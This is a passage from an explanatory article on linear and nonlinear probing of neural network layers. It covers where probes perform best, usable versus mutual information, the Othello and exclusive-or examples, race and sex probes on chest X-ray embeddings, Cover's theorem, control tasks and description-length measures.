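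Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, ran a much larger comparison, with more than 144,000 probe evaluations. In nine language models tested on 24 classification tasks, probes performed best between 50% and 70% of the way through the network. In 15 image models tested on 18 datasets, they most often performed best at the last layer. Whether an image model was autoregressive did not clearly determine its best depth. Among models with 307 million parameters, the last layer matched the best result on at least 8 of the 18 datasets for AIMv2, a successor to AIM, and on at least 9 for DINOv3, which is not autoregressive.

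The similarity between the probe's data and the model's training data had a clearer effect. Odonnat and colleagues fitted probes to clean photographs and tested them on blurred or noisy versions. The best layer came earlier as the corruption got stronger. They also probed an image model before and after fine-tuning it (training it further) on the probe's dataset. Before fine-tuning, middle layers did best if the dataset was very different from the original training data. Afterwards, accuracy rose steadily towards the last layer. This comparison is the best evidence for Alain and Bengio's explanation, because only the model's training changed, while the architecture and the probe's labels stayed the same.

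The advantage of middle layers may be smaller than it appears. A transformer layer involves several steps, and Odonnat and colleagues read the activations after each one. When they read the layer's output, as is usual, moving from the last layer to 60% depth improved the language models' accuracy by only about half a percentage point on average and made one of the nine models less accurate. Reading the activation after the layer's second normalization step, at the same depth, improved accuracy by 2.4 points, so much of the gain came from choosing a different step rather than a different layer.

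### Different properties, different curves

The best layer also depends on the property. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 language models for a word's lemma, such as "walk" for "walked", and for its inflection, such as the past tense. Linear probes identified the lemma with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in the first layers, but their accuracy declined in later layers. In DeBERTa-v3-large, it fell from 0.9 to 0.3. For inflection, accuracy stayed between 0.9 and 1.0 in every layer.

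The lemma is close to the model's input, so it is easy to read in the early layers, and later layers need not keep it in that form. Small nonlinear classifiers lost less accuracy than the linear probes did, so the later layers still held some information about the lemma that a weighted sum could no longer recover.

Several studies found that probe accuracy rises early and then stays flat. In *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026), linear probes identify which of the "Big Five" personality traits a questionnaire item is about. Their accuracy is high by about 20% of the model's depth and remains so to the end. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) reports a similar plateau for Bloom's taxonomy, which sorts questions into six levels of difficulty. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), however, probes for whether a mathematical problem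 can be solved do best in the middle-to-late layers, then level off or get slightly worse.

Even in models with the same architecture, probe accuracy for the same property can change differently from layer to layer. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) tests how well probes distinguish positive from negative text in two 12-layer diffusion models, which generate text by a method other than next-token prediction. In one model, accuracy rose from 80.9% at the first layer to 84.7% at layer 8. In the other, which had a different training objective, it fell from 81.5% to 77.8% and then recovered to 82.1%.

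Claims about the exact layer where a probe performs best need more caution than claims about the general shape of the curve. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports how well probes detect false statements at different layers, although these results come from nonlinear probes. For one Qwen model, the best layer was 19, 25 or 21, depending on the dataset. On an artificial dataset, several late layers reached an AUROC of 1.000, so choosing one as the best was arbitrary.

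In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, Bouwens probed four language models for 16 task categories, using 215 prompts. Some categories, such as spatial navigation, became decodable in earlier layers than others in all four models. But the exact order depended heavily on how Bouwens scaled the activations before fitting the probes. The rank correlation with the original order was only 0.287 without scaling, and 0.101 when each activation was scaled to the same length.

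### Where the claim holds

Alain and Bengio's claim holds for a network's own training labels and for data similar to its training data. Under those conditions, linear separability generally rises towards the output in image classifiers, both convolutional networks and transformers, though it may level off well before the last layer if the task is easy. For other labels, separability may peak near the input, in the middle or at the end, and in language models it often peaks in the middle.

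Race and sex are usually "other labels" in this sense, because a disease classifier is not trained to predict them. Many medical studies probe only the last embedding before the output. Even if a probe for race does poorly there, a linear probe might still predict race from an earlier layer.

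## Information that is present and information a linear probe can read

No layer of a network can add information about the image, yet linear probes often predict the label better from later layers. Alain and Bengio noticed this apparent contradiction. Resolving it also explains why a linear probe can miss a property that a layer encodes.

### The data processing inequality

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a label Y and an activation h, it is

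I(Y; h) = H(Y) − H(Y | h)

The entropy H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) measures, in bits, how uncertain the label is before the activation h is known. H(Y | h) is the average uncertainty that remains after making the best possible use of h. If half the photographs in a set show a lion, the entropy is one bit. If every activation then leaves a 90% probability of one answer and 10% of the other, the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, and the mutual information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

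The data processing inequality states that processing data cannot increase its mutual information with anything else. For the first two layers of a network, with activations h⁽¹⁾ and h⁽²⁾, this means

I(Y; h⁽²⁾) ≤ I(Y; h⁽¹⁾) ≤ I(Y; image)

The inequality holds only if the second layer gets all its information about the image through the first. A skip connection can break this condition. Alain and Bengio's 128-layer digit network had one, so its second half could have information about the digits that the idle first half had lost.

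Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with a hex dump, which prints the bytes of a file as rows of digits and letters. They describe the hex dump as containing more information, but a person facing the lion could use only the picture in time to escape. They write that "computational convenience matters" and conclude that networks turn their input into a form that is easier to compute with, even if some information is lost.

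### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this idea into a formula. Mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu and colleagues instead restrict the observer to a family V of predictors, such as all linear classifiers. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average loss that any predictor f in the family can approach:

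H_V(Y | h) = lowest average of −ln f(Y | h), over all f in V

Here f(Y | h) is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label after receiving h. H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss without h. Usable information is the difference:

I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h)

If V contains all linear softmax classifiers, H_V(Y | h) is the cross-entropy loss of an ideal linear probe on new data. Suppose half the patients in a dataset are female. Without the activation, the best possible loss is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the best linear probe has a loss of 0.20 nats, the activation holds 0.49 nats of linearly usable information about sex, out of a possible 0.69.

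If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. For linear regression, with suitable assumptions about the errors, it equals the variance of the target multiplied by R², the share of that variance explained. The R² of a linear probe for age is therefore a rescaled version of usable information.

Usable information does not obey the data processing inequality, so computation can increase it. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has high mutual information with the sender's plans because an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. A reader without that power learns almost nothing from it. Decrypting the message adds no mutual information, but it greatly increases the information that this reader can use. Similarly, a layer can make a label easier for a linear classifier to predict while the mutual information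 stays the same or falls.

### The argument for stronger probes

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that mutual information is the natural measure of what a representation encodes about a property. A probe's average loss is at least as large as the uncertainty about the property that remains once the representation is known. Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. On this view, researchers have no reason to prefer a linear probe to a deep network that predicts better.

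Pimentel and colleagues then applied the data processing inequality to the language model BERT. BERT computes its embeddings from a sentence, so they cannot hold more information about a property such as parts of speech than the sentence does. If different sentences always produce different embeddings, the sentence can be recovered from its embeddings, so they hold exactly as much of this information as the sentence. We know this without fitting a probe. A perfect probe would therefore measure how well sentences determine parts of speech, which is a fact about language that doesn't depend on BERT.

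The assumption that embeddings are unique now has strong support for a related kind of model. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that decoder-only transformers, the usual architecture for text generation, almost surely give different prompts different activations at the last token. The proof holds for models with random initial weights after any finite number of ordinary training steps. They also compared billions of pairs of activations from six language models, found no two that were identical, and wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the activations of all its tokens at one layer. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that the models are invertible only for inputs that are real sequences of tokens, not for arbitrary vectors.

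The result does not apply to every image network. The proof requires smooth activation functions, and ReLU is not smooth. The small textbook network described earlier maps four different inputs to the activation (0, 0), so nobody could recover the input from that activation. A layer of a medical image network may therefore have lost some information about race altogether, whereas a language model probably still contains the information that a linear probe fails to read.

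Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged the main reply to their argument, that BERT may make the information in a sentence easier to extract. They did not try to measure ease of extraction, but their experiments show why it matters. A BERT embedding determines the word it stands for, so in theory it cannot hold less information about the word's part of speech than fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. Yet in six of eleven languages, their estimate of this information was lower for BERT. In Turkish, the remaining uncertainty about part of speech was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 bits with fastText. They had trained 50 deep networks for each estimate and kept the best, and they attributed the theoretically impossible result to limited training data.

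Even powerful probes therefore measure the information that a particular learner can use, not mutual information itself. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) accounts for this limit by measuring how much information a learner can extract from a given amount of data. With very little data, a learner given BERT's long embeddings did worse than one that used only the frequency of each label.

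Pimentel and colleagues' argument is a good reason not to describe a linear probe as measuring how much information a layer "contains". The narrower question of whether a weighted sum can read that information from the layer still applies. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same distinction, explaining that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high mutual information with a property but little usable information about it.

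### The exclusive-or example

The smallest example of such an encoding is the exclusive-or. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. The label is 1 if their product is positive and 0 if it is negative. A linear classifier with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b gives these scores:

| x₁ | x₂ | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | b + (w₁ + w₂) |
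| −1 | −1 | 1 | b − (w₁ + w₂) |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | b + (w₁ − w₂) |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | b − (w₁ − w₂) |

The two scores for label 1 lie at equal distances above and below b, and so do the two scores for label 0. If the scores for label 1 are farther from b, one is above both scores for label 0 and the other is below both, so two of the four pairs are in the right order. If the scores for label 0 are farther from b, each score for label 1 is above one of them and below the other, so two pairs are again in the right order. Ties give the same total. The AUROC is therefore 0.5 for every choice of weights and bias.

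The activation still determines the label completely, so the mutual information is one bit, even though the linearly usable information is zero. If we add the product x₁x₂ as a third coordinate, a probe can put all its weight on that coordinate, and the AUROC rises to 1.0.

A network can do the equivalent with one layer of two ReLU units:

u₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)  and  u₂ = max(0, −x₁ − x₂)

The inputs with label 1 become (2, 0) and (0, 2), and both inputs with label 0 become (0, 0). The line u₁ + u₂ = 1 separates the two labels. The layer's output no longer distinguishes the two inputs with label 0, so it carries 1.5 bits about the input instead of 2. But it still carries the full bit about the label, and a linear probe can now read it.

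### The Othello board

The exclusive-or appeared in a real network trained on Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board and flip the discs they trap. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the list of moves and learned to predict a legal next move, with an error rate of 0.01%. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether it also represented the state of the board.

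Li and colleagues fitted probes to predict whether each square on the board was black, white or empty. The linear probes' error never fell below 20%, and it was only about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer reached an error of 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network but labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player at that step, instead of black or white. Their linear probes were at most 75.0% accurate for black, white and empty, but accuracy reached 99.6% with the new labels.

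The players alternate, so a black disc is "mine" on odd moves and "yours" on even ones. If we write black, "mine" and odd as 1, and white, "yours" and even as −1, a disc's colour is the product of its "mine"/"yours" value and the move's odd/even value. A linear probe fitted to all moves cannot compute that product, but a probe with a hidden layer can. On odd moves, the colour labels match the "mine"/"yours" labels, so a linear probe fitted only to those moves could have read the colours too.

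The old linear probes did better than guessing because empty squares don't depend on whose turn it is. About 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty. A probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 76% of the time, close to the 75.0% that Nanda and colleagues measured. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear probes for "mine" and "yours" work even in a single-layer version of the network.

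A linear probe may perform poorly because of the labels the researcher chose. In medicine, race labels usually come from categories in hospital records, and a network may respond to differences between images that do not match those categories.

### Race and sex in chest X-ray embeddings

Medical models can show a similar gap between linear and nonlinear probes. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, examined six models of a type called CLIP, which learns to give an image and its description similar embeddings. In this case, the descriptions were mostly radiology reports. Sourget and colleagues split the X-rays by patient and used the image embeddings to predict sensitive attributes, once with a linear probe and once with a small neural network with one hidden layer. The table shows the average AUROC:

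| Model | Race, linear | Race, small network | Sex, linear | Sex, small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| BioViL | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| BioViL-T | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| CheXzero | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| CXR-CLIP | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The small network showed that BioViL's embeddings held information about race. A researcher using only a linear probe might have concluded that they held none. Plots of the embeddings' two main directions of variation would not have helped, since they showed no clear pattern for race, sex or age in any of the models.

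The gap does not prove that BioViL encodes race nonlinearly. An AUROC of 0.45 is worse than guessing, which points to noise or a poorly fitted probe. Sourget and colleagues fitted the linear probes step by step and tuned only the learning rate, so some may not have reached the best linear classifier. The table gives no margins of error, but the difference for sex in MedCLIP, 0.59 against 0.94, is too large to be due to chance in a test of reasonable size. The more cautious reading is that the embeddings encode both attributes, and that linear probes, as fitted here, missed much of this information in some models and none in others.

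### What a failed probe shows

A probe can also fail because the data are too few or too diluted. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) worked out when such a failure is informative. They fitted linear probes for gender, race, religion and age to the activations of six language models. When every sentence contained an explicit marker, such as "man" or "woman", the AUROC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. When only 30% of the sentences had a marker and the others had random labels, the AUROC for the same models fell to between 0.67 and 0.73.

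Most of the drop follows from how AUROC is calculated. AUROC compares pairs of cases, and a probe that recognizes every marker can order a pair correctly if at least one of the two sentences contains a marker. When only 30% of sentences have a marker, neither sentence has one in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs. The probe has to guess on those pairs and gets half of them wrong, so the best possible AUROC is about 0.755. The same would apply to X-rays if only some of them showed a visible sign of the attribute.

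Small test sets make it harder still to recognize a weak signal. If the scores are unrelated to the labels, the AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

σ₀ = √((n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊ n₋))

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative test cases. With 50 of each, σ₀ is 0.058. A test at the usual 5% level would then have an 80% chance of detecting a signal only if the true AUROC were about 0.64 or higher. To detect a true AUROC of 0.55 equally reliably, a researcher would need about 820 test cases, half of them positive.

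A probe needs more test cases when the groups are unequal in size. With 1,000 test cases, σ₀ is 0.018 if the groups are equal, but 0.042 if only 50 cases are positive. A probe for a small racial group can therefore miss a signal as strong as one that a probe for sex would detect with the same number of images. The formula also assumes that cases are independent, so several X-rays of one patient provide less information than the same number from different patients. Hai and Li recommend calling a result below the detection threshold "underpowered" rather than "unbiased".

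Hai and Li's power calculation assumes that the two classes form clusters with different centres. In the exclusive-or example, both classes are centred at (0, 0), so their separation is zero by Hai and Li's measure, and a linear probe would fail with any amount of data. A power calculation can show that a test was large enough to find a linear signal, but it cannot rule out a nonlinear one.

A nonlinear probe does not always help. In 72 comparisons on the language models, each with 300 examples, Hai and Li's small neural networks had a median AUROC 0.015 lower than the linear probes. They were better by more than 0.005 in only four comparisons. Sourget and colleagues found the opposite for most of their models. One likely reason is that explicit words such as "man" and "woman" are easy to read linearly, so a more flexible probe could add little and had more weights to fit.

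If a well-fitted linear probe scores close to 0.5 on a large test set, a linear classifier trained on that much data could not predict those labels from that layer. The property may still be linearly decodable from another layer, or with other labels or more training data. It may also be present in a nonlinear form, which can remain even after researchers remove everything a linear classifier could use. If stronger probes also fail, the property is more likely to be absent, but no finite set of probes can prove that it is.

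### The linear representation hypothesis

How much a linear probe misses depends on how often networks encode properties nonlinearly. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent concepts as directions in activation space, and the position along a direction shows how strongly the concept is present. Nanda and colleagues trace the idea to 2013 work on word embeddings by Mikolov and colleagues. If the hypothesis is right, a linear probe with suitable labels should find most of the concepts a network represents.

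The Othello network is good evidence for the hypothesis. A property that had seemed nonlinear turned out to be almost perfectly linear when the labels suited the game, in which the rules for a legal move are the same for both players. Nanda and colleagues also added the probes' directions to the network's activations to change the state of a square. The network's predictions then had an average of 0.10 errors when compared with the legal moves on the altered board, down from 2.72 without the change. Li and colleagues' more complicated method, which used nonlinear probes, did about as well, with 0.12 errors.

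Networks may favour storing concepts along directions because each unit begins by computing a weighted sum, so the next layer can read a concept stored this way in a single step. Nanda and colleagues suggest this explanation but leave a full account to later work.

Some representations do not fit the idea of one direction per concept. Language models can arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example, which takes two dimensions. This is less of a problem for linear probes than for the strict hypothesis, because a straight line can separate any one point on a circle from the others. Linear probes may also be able to detect the exclusive-or of two features more often than one would expect. In experiments with language models, when two features were linearly decodable, their exclusive-or often was too, even if the model had no obvious use for it. A successful linear probe is therefore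 weaker evidence that the model represents the property as a concept of its own.

Whether a representation counts as linear also depends on how we describe the property. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravity and has a unit equal to the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. If researchers may always look for another description after a linear probe fails, the linear representation hypothesis becomes hard to refute. The Othello result is less open to this objection than most, because the new labels had a clear rationale and changing the activations provided a separate test.

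The hypothesis is also most convincing for properties that a network needs for its task, as the Othello network needs to track the state of the board. A disease classifier has no comparable need to represent race or sex as a separate direction, though it may do so anyway, as strong linear results for some of the chest X-ray models suggest. The hypothesis therefore gives little reason to assume that a sensitive attribute is absent when a linear probe does not find it.

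## How much of the result comes from the probe

A linear probe can miss a property that a layer encodes. It can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with the model, because the probe is itself a trained classifier. Suppose a probe predicts race from the embeddings of a chest X-ray model with an AUROC of 0.80. The conclusion that the model learned to encode race rests on four premises:

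1. The probe reaches this score on patients who played no part in fitting it.
2. It found a general pattern in the activations, and did not just memorize which label belongs to which recognizable item.
3. It would score lower on the raw images or on the activations of an untrained network.
4. The X-rays of the two groups do not differ in some incidental way that gives the labels away without the model.

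The first premise is enough if "encode" means only that a stated kind of probe can recover the property. But researchers usually want to say something about the model, and that requires the other premises too. Where Alain and Bengio compare a probe to a thermometer, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare it to a craftsperson, whose results depend on their own abilities as well as on their materials.

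### Cover's count

With enough features, a linear classifier can fit labels that mean nothing. In 1965 Thomas Cover published a formula for how often this happens. Take n points with d features each, and a linear classifier without a bias term, so that its boundary passes through the origin. There are 2ⁿ ways to divide the points into two classes. Suppose the points are in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. The number of divisions that the classifier can fit perfectly is then

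C(n, d) = 2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1)]

where (a choose k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of a, and is zero if k is larger than a. For four points with two features, this gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 possible divisions.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. Add a new point to n old ones. If a boundary can achieve some division of the old points while passing exactly through the new one, a tiny tilt puts the new point on either side, so that division becomes two. Any other division remains one. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so C(n, d−1) divisions become two, and

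C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1)

Applying this rule repeatedly leads to the formula.

Embeddings commonly have 768 numbers. For up to 768 points, the sum includes every possible term and comes to 2ⁿ, so the classifier can fit every labelling. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) notes that the classifier can fit exactly half of the labellings when there are twice as many points as features, which here means 1,536 points. The share drops sharply around that number, from more than 99.9% of labellings at 1,400 points to fewer than one in 20,000 at 1,700. A bias term has the same effect as one more feature.

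Perfect training accuracy on 700 X-rays is therefore no evidence for such a probe, which could have done equally well if the researcher had assigned the labels by tossing a coin. Cover also found that the label of a new point is likely to be ambiguous unless the training points outnumber the classifier's capacity, which is twice the number of features. A label is ambiguous if boundaries that fit the training data perfectly can put the new point in either class. With 500 training cases and 768 features, every new case is ambiguous, so the prediction depends on which boundary the fitting procedure selects. A penalty on large weights makes the basis for that selection explicit and stops the probe from fitting some labellings, so it can help a probe predict new cases even when the training set is small.

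Real activations often vary in fewer directions than they have numbers, which lowers the capacity. If the points lie in a subspace, the formula holds with the subspace's dimension in place of d, according to *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020). If activations of 768 numbers varied in only 100 directions, the classifier could fit every labelling of 100 points and half the labellings of 200. The number of features is therefore an upper limit on how much a linear probe can memorize. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, extended the count to data made up of several flat or curved pieces.

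Large medical datasets are well beyond this limit. The 76,205 training scans from CheXpert amount to about 74 for each of DenseNet-121's 1,024 features, so a linear probe has practically no chance of fitting random labels perfectly. With only a few hundred scans from one hospital, it could. Hai and Li show that the gap between training and test performance also shrinks with more data, in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many examples.

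### Control tasks and selectivity

Testing on new examples can remedy this, but not if something recognizable appears in both the training and test sets, as slices of the same brains did in Yagis and colleagues' experiment. The same problem can arise with text, so Hai and Li keep all sentences built from the same template in the same set.

In part-of-speech tagging, each word in a sentence gets one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. Many words nearly always have the same tag, so a probe can do well by recognizing the word and recalling its tag. Even when researchers use different sentences for training and testing, common words appear in both sets.

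Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorize. For each word, they drew a part-of-speech tag at random, following the frequencies of the real tags, and used it wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might be tagged as an adverb every time. The model could not have learned these assignments, so the probe has to memorize them word by word. Apart from lucky guesses, it can tag a test word correctly only if the word also occurred in its training data. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

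They probed the first contextual layer of ELMo, a language model that processes sentences word by word in both directions:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to ten weighted sums | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

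The large hidden layer improved accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points, but it let the probe memorize most of the random ones. Even the linear probe, with 1,024 features and 45 tags, has 46,080 weights, enough to get 71.2% of the random tags right.

On a harder task, memorizing was even easier than learning the grammar. The probe had to find the word on which each word depends grammatically, such as the verb for its subject. In the control task, each word was randomly assigned to point to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last, and kept that assignment wherever it appeared. A probe with one hidden layer got 92.3% of the real links right and 93.0% of the arbitrary ones, a selectivity of −0.7.

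Hewitt and Liang found that smaller hidden layers, fewer training sentences and penalties on large weights could make tagging probes more selective with little loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe's input and hidden layers during fitting, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably make them more selective. Researchers usually adjust such settings to close the gap between training and test accuracy. Closing that gap does not ensure that a probe is selective, because memorized words recur in the test set, so memorization raises test accuracy too.

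The random labels in the brain-scan experiment are a control task with people in place of words. Splitting the scans by person was enough to keep memorization from raising the test score, so a control task with one random label per patient adds little to a medical study that already splits its data by patient. Assigning random labels to things that appear in both the training and test sets, such as hospitals or scanners, would be more informative.

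Some recent studies adapt the control to the structure of their data. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a "patch", which inserts a hidden state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning, will succeed. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, to test whether the probe can distinguish successes from failures without relying on position. Selectivity, here the AUROC with real labels minus the AUROC with shuffled labels, was positive for all 50 main probes and averaged 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. A medical study could similarly shuffle race labels among patients of the same hospital.

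A single random assignment may be unusually easy or hard, so it is better to use several. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled the labels ten times across three trained copies of each model. In a task with two equally common answers, average control accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes were at least 99.97% accurate.

### The case against restraining probes

Pimentel and colleagues argued that the best-performing probe gives the best estimate of mutual information. They see no difference between a representation encoding a property and a probe learning the task, because a probe can learn to predict the property from the activations only if the activations contain that information.

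They also object to the control task itself. Its best solution is a lookup table that returns the tag a word had in training, or the most common tag if the word is new. Choosing probes for their selectivity therefore means choosing ones that are bad at memorizing, even though knowing a language is partly a matter of memorizing words.

Pimentel and colleagues prefer to keep a strong probe and weaken the representation. They replace each BERT embedding with a vector that identifies only the word, and measure how much this increases uncertainty about the tag. In English, 0.39 bits of uncertainty remain with fastText's word vectors and 0.23 with BERT, so the estimated gain from context is 0.16 bits.

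*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) compared the two approaches on part-of-speech tagging in English, French and Spanish. It found that, despite their differences in principle, they led to largely the same choice of probes, and it recommended using either one rather than accuracy alone.

A more serious problem for selectivity is that control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that gets tags from a language model through a learned prompt instead of a separate classifier. The method got 74.48% of random tags right, which would make it look unselective, although other tests in the same study suggested otherwise. Its control accuracy fell substantially when the language model had random weights. To memorize a tag for each word, a probe needs activations in which the word is easy to recognize,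 and how easy this is varies between models and layers.

The probe's contribution to the result complicates comparisons between layers. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that words are easier to recognize in the first layer, in which case the second layer's higher selectivity would not prove that it represents parts of speech better. Selectivity is safer for comparing probes on the same layer than for comparing layers.

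### Description length

Two probes can be equally accurate even though one needed far more weights or training examples. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, use a score that accounts for this difference as well as accuracy. In their setup, Alice has the activations and the labels, and Bob has only the activations. The score is the number of bits Alice must send for Bob to know every label. The message is shorter when the labels are easier to learn from the activations.

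In their "online" code, Alice sends the labels in blocks:

1. She sends the first block without a probe, at a cost of log₂ K bits per label for K classes.
2. Alice and Bob each fit the same probe to the labels sent so far, using the same starting weights and procedure, so they get identical probes.
3. Alice uses the probe's probabilities to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
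4. They refit the probe to the larger set and continue until Bob has all the labels.

With t₁ labels in the first block, and pᵢ for the probe fitted to blocks 1 to i, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i+1 | their activations)

In an example with eight patients and two classes, the first two labels take 2 bits to send. If the probe fitted to them gives the correct class a probability of 0.75 for each of the next two patients, their labels take 0.83 bits in total. If the refitted probe gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 for each of the last four, their labels take 0.61 bits in total. The whole message is 3.44 bits long, compared with 8 bits without a probe. A probe that needed more labels to learn equally well would require a longer message.

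Voita and Titov's other code explicitly transmits the probe's weights as well as the labels, and counts the bits used for both. A weight that can vary without harming the predictions needs little precision and therefore few bits, so fitting the probe to minimize the total number of bits also removes units it does not need.

They used Hewitt and Liang's tagging and control tasks with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 holds the embedding of each word before ELMo takes account of its context:

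| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags, which depend only on the word, than on the real ones, which also depend on context. But the random tags took 1.7 times as many bits to encode. The code that sends the probe's weights gave similar results. At layer 1, it reduced the probe's two hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for the real tags, but kept 272 and 260 for the random ones.

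Description length was also less sensitive than accuracy to the design of the probe. Voita and Titov tried ten designs at layer 0. Accuracy was higher for the real tags than for random ones in only two designs, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Description length still depends on the kind of probe and the amount of data, as usable information does, and the comparison with random tags covers only one task and one language model. But it gives a concrete meaning to the "ease of extraction" that Pimentel and colleagues left undefined.

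### Untrained networks and raw inputs

Alain and Bengio's digit network showed why a trained network should be compared with an untrained one as a baseline. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) found that a trained network's advantage over an untrained one can depend on how much data the probe gets.

They compared trained and untrained LSTMs, the type of recurrent network used in ELMo, with a probe that had one hidden layer. They also included a baseline that needs no network, which gives each word its most frequent tag in the training data. The table shows tagging accuracy at each network's best layer:

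| Share of the probe's training data | Trained language model | Untrained network | Most frequent tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96.9% | 93.8% | 89.9% |
| 10% | 96.1% | 90.6% | 88.6% |
| 1% | 94.8% | 79.5% | 81.8% |

When the probe was trained on all the data, the trained model scored only about three points higher than one with random weights. With 1% of the data, the gap was 15 points, and the untrained model did worse than the word list. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with plenty of data memorizes combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. They tested this by training probes to identify the neighbouring words, and the untrained networks did better than every trained one. The random layers had mixed the words together without discarding much, so a well-trained probe could recover them.

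A large training set therefore protects a probe against the overfitting that Cover's formula describes, but gives it more opportunity to memorize items that recur. Repeating the probe with different amounts of data and reporting the whole curve helps to show these effects. Description length captures much of the same information in a single number. Voita and Titov compared tagging probes on a trained ELMo and on one with random weights above the word embeddings. At the first contextual layer, accuracy was 97.8% for the trained model and 95.7% for the random one, but the online code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

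For images, the equivalent of the word list is a classifier fitted to the pixels or to simple summaries such as average brightness. Testing whether a model *learned* to encode a sensitive attribute such as race requires such a baseline, because probes can predict race to some extent even from random features. A strong baseline does not make race any less decodable from the trained model, and a disease classifier could exploit that information whether or not training put it there.

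### Surface differences between the datasets

A probe can also succeed because the researcher's two sets of examples differ in some way other than the one being studied, and tests with random labels and untrained networks do not reveal this. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) addresses this problem in studies of benchmark contamination, which check whether a language model saw test questions during training. Researchers train a probe to separate suspect questions from questions the model cannot have seen. But if the unseen questions are newer, the probe can separate them by topic or style.

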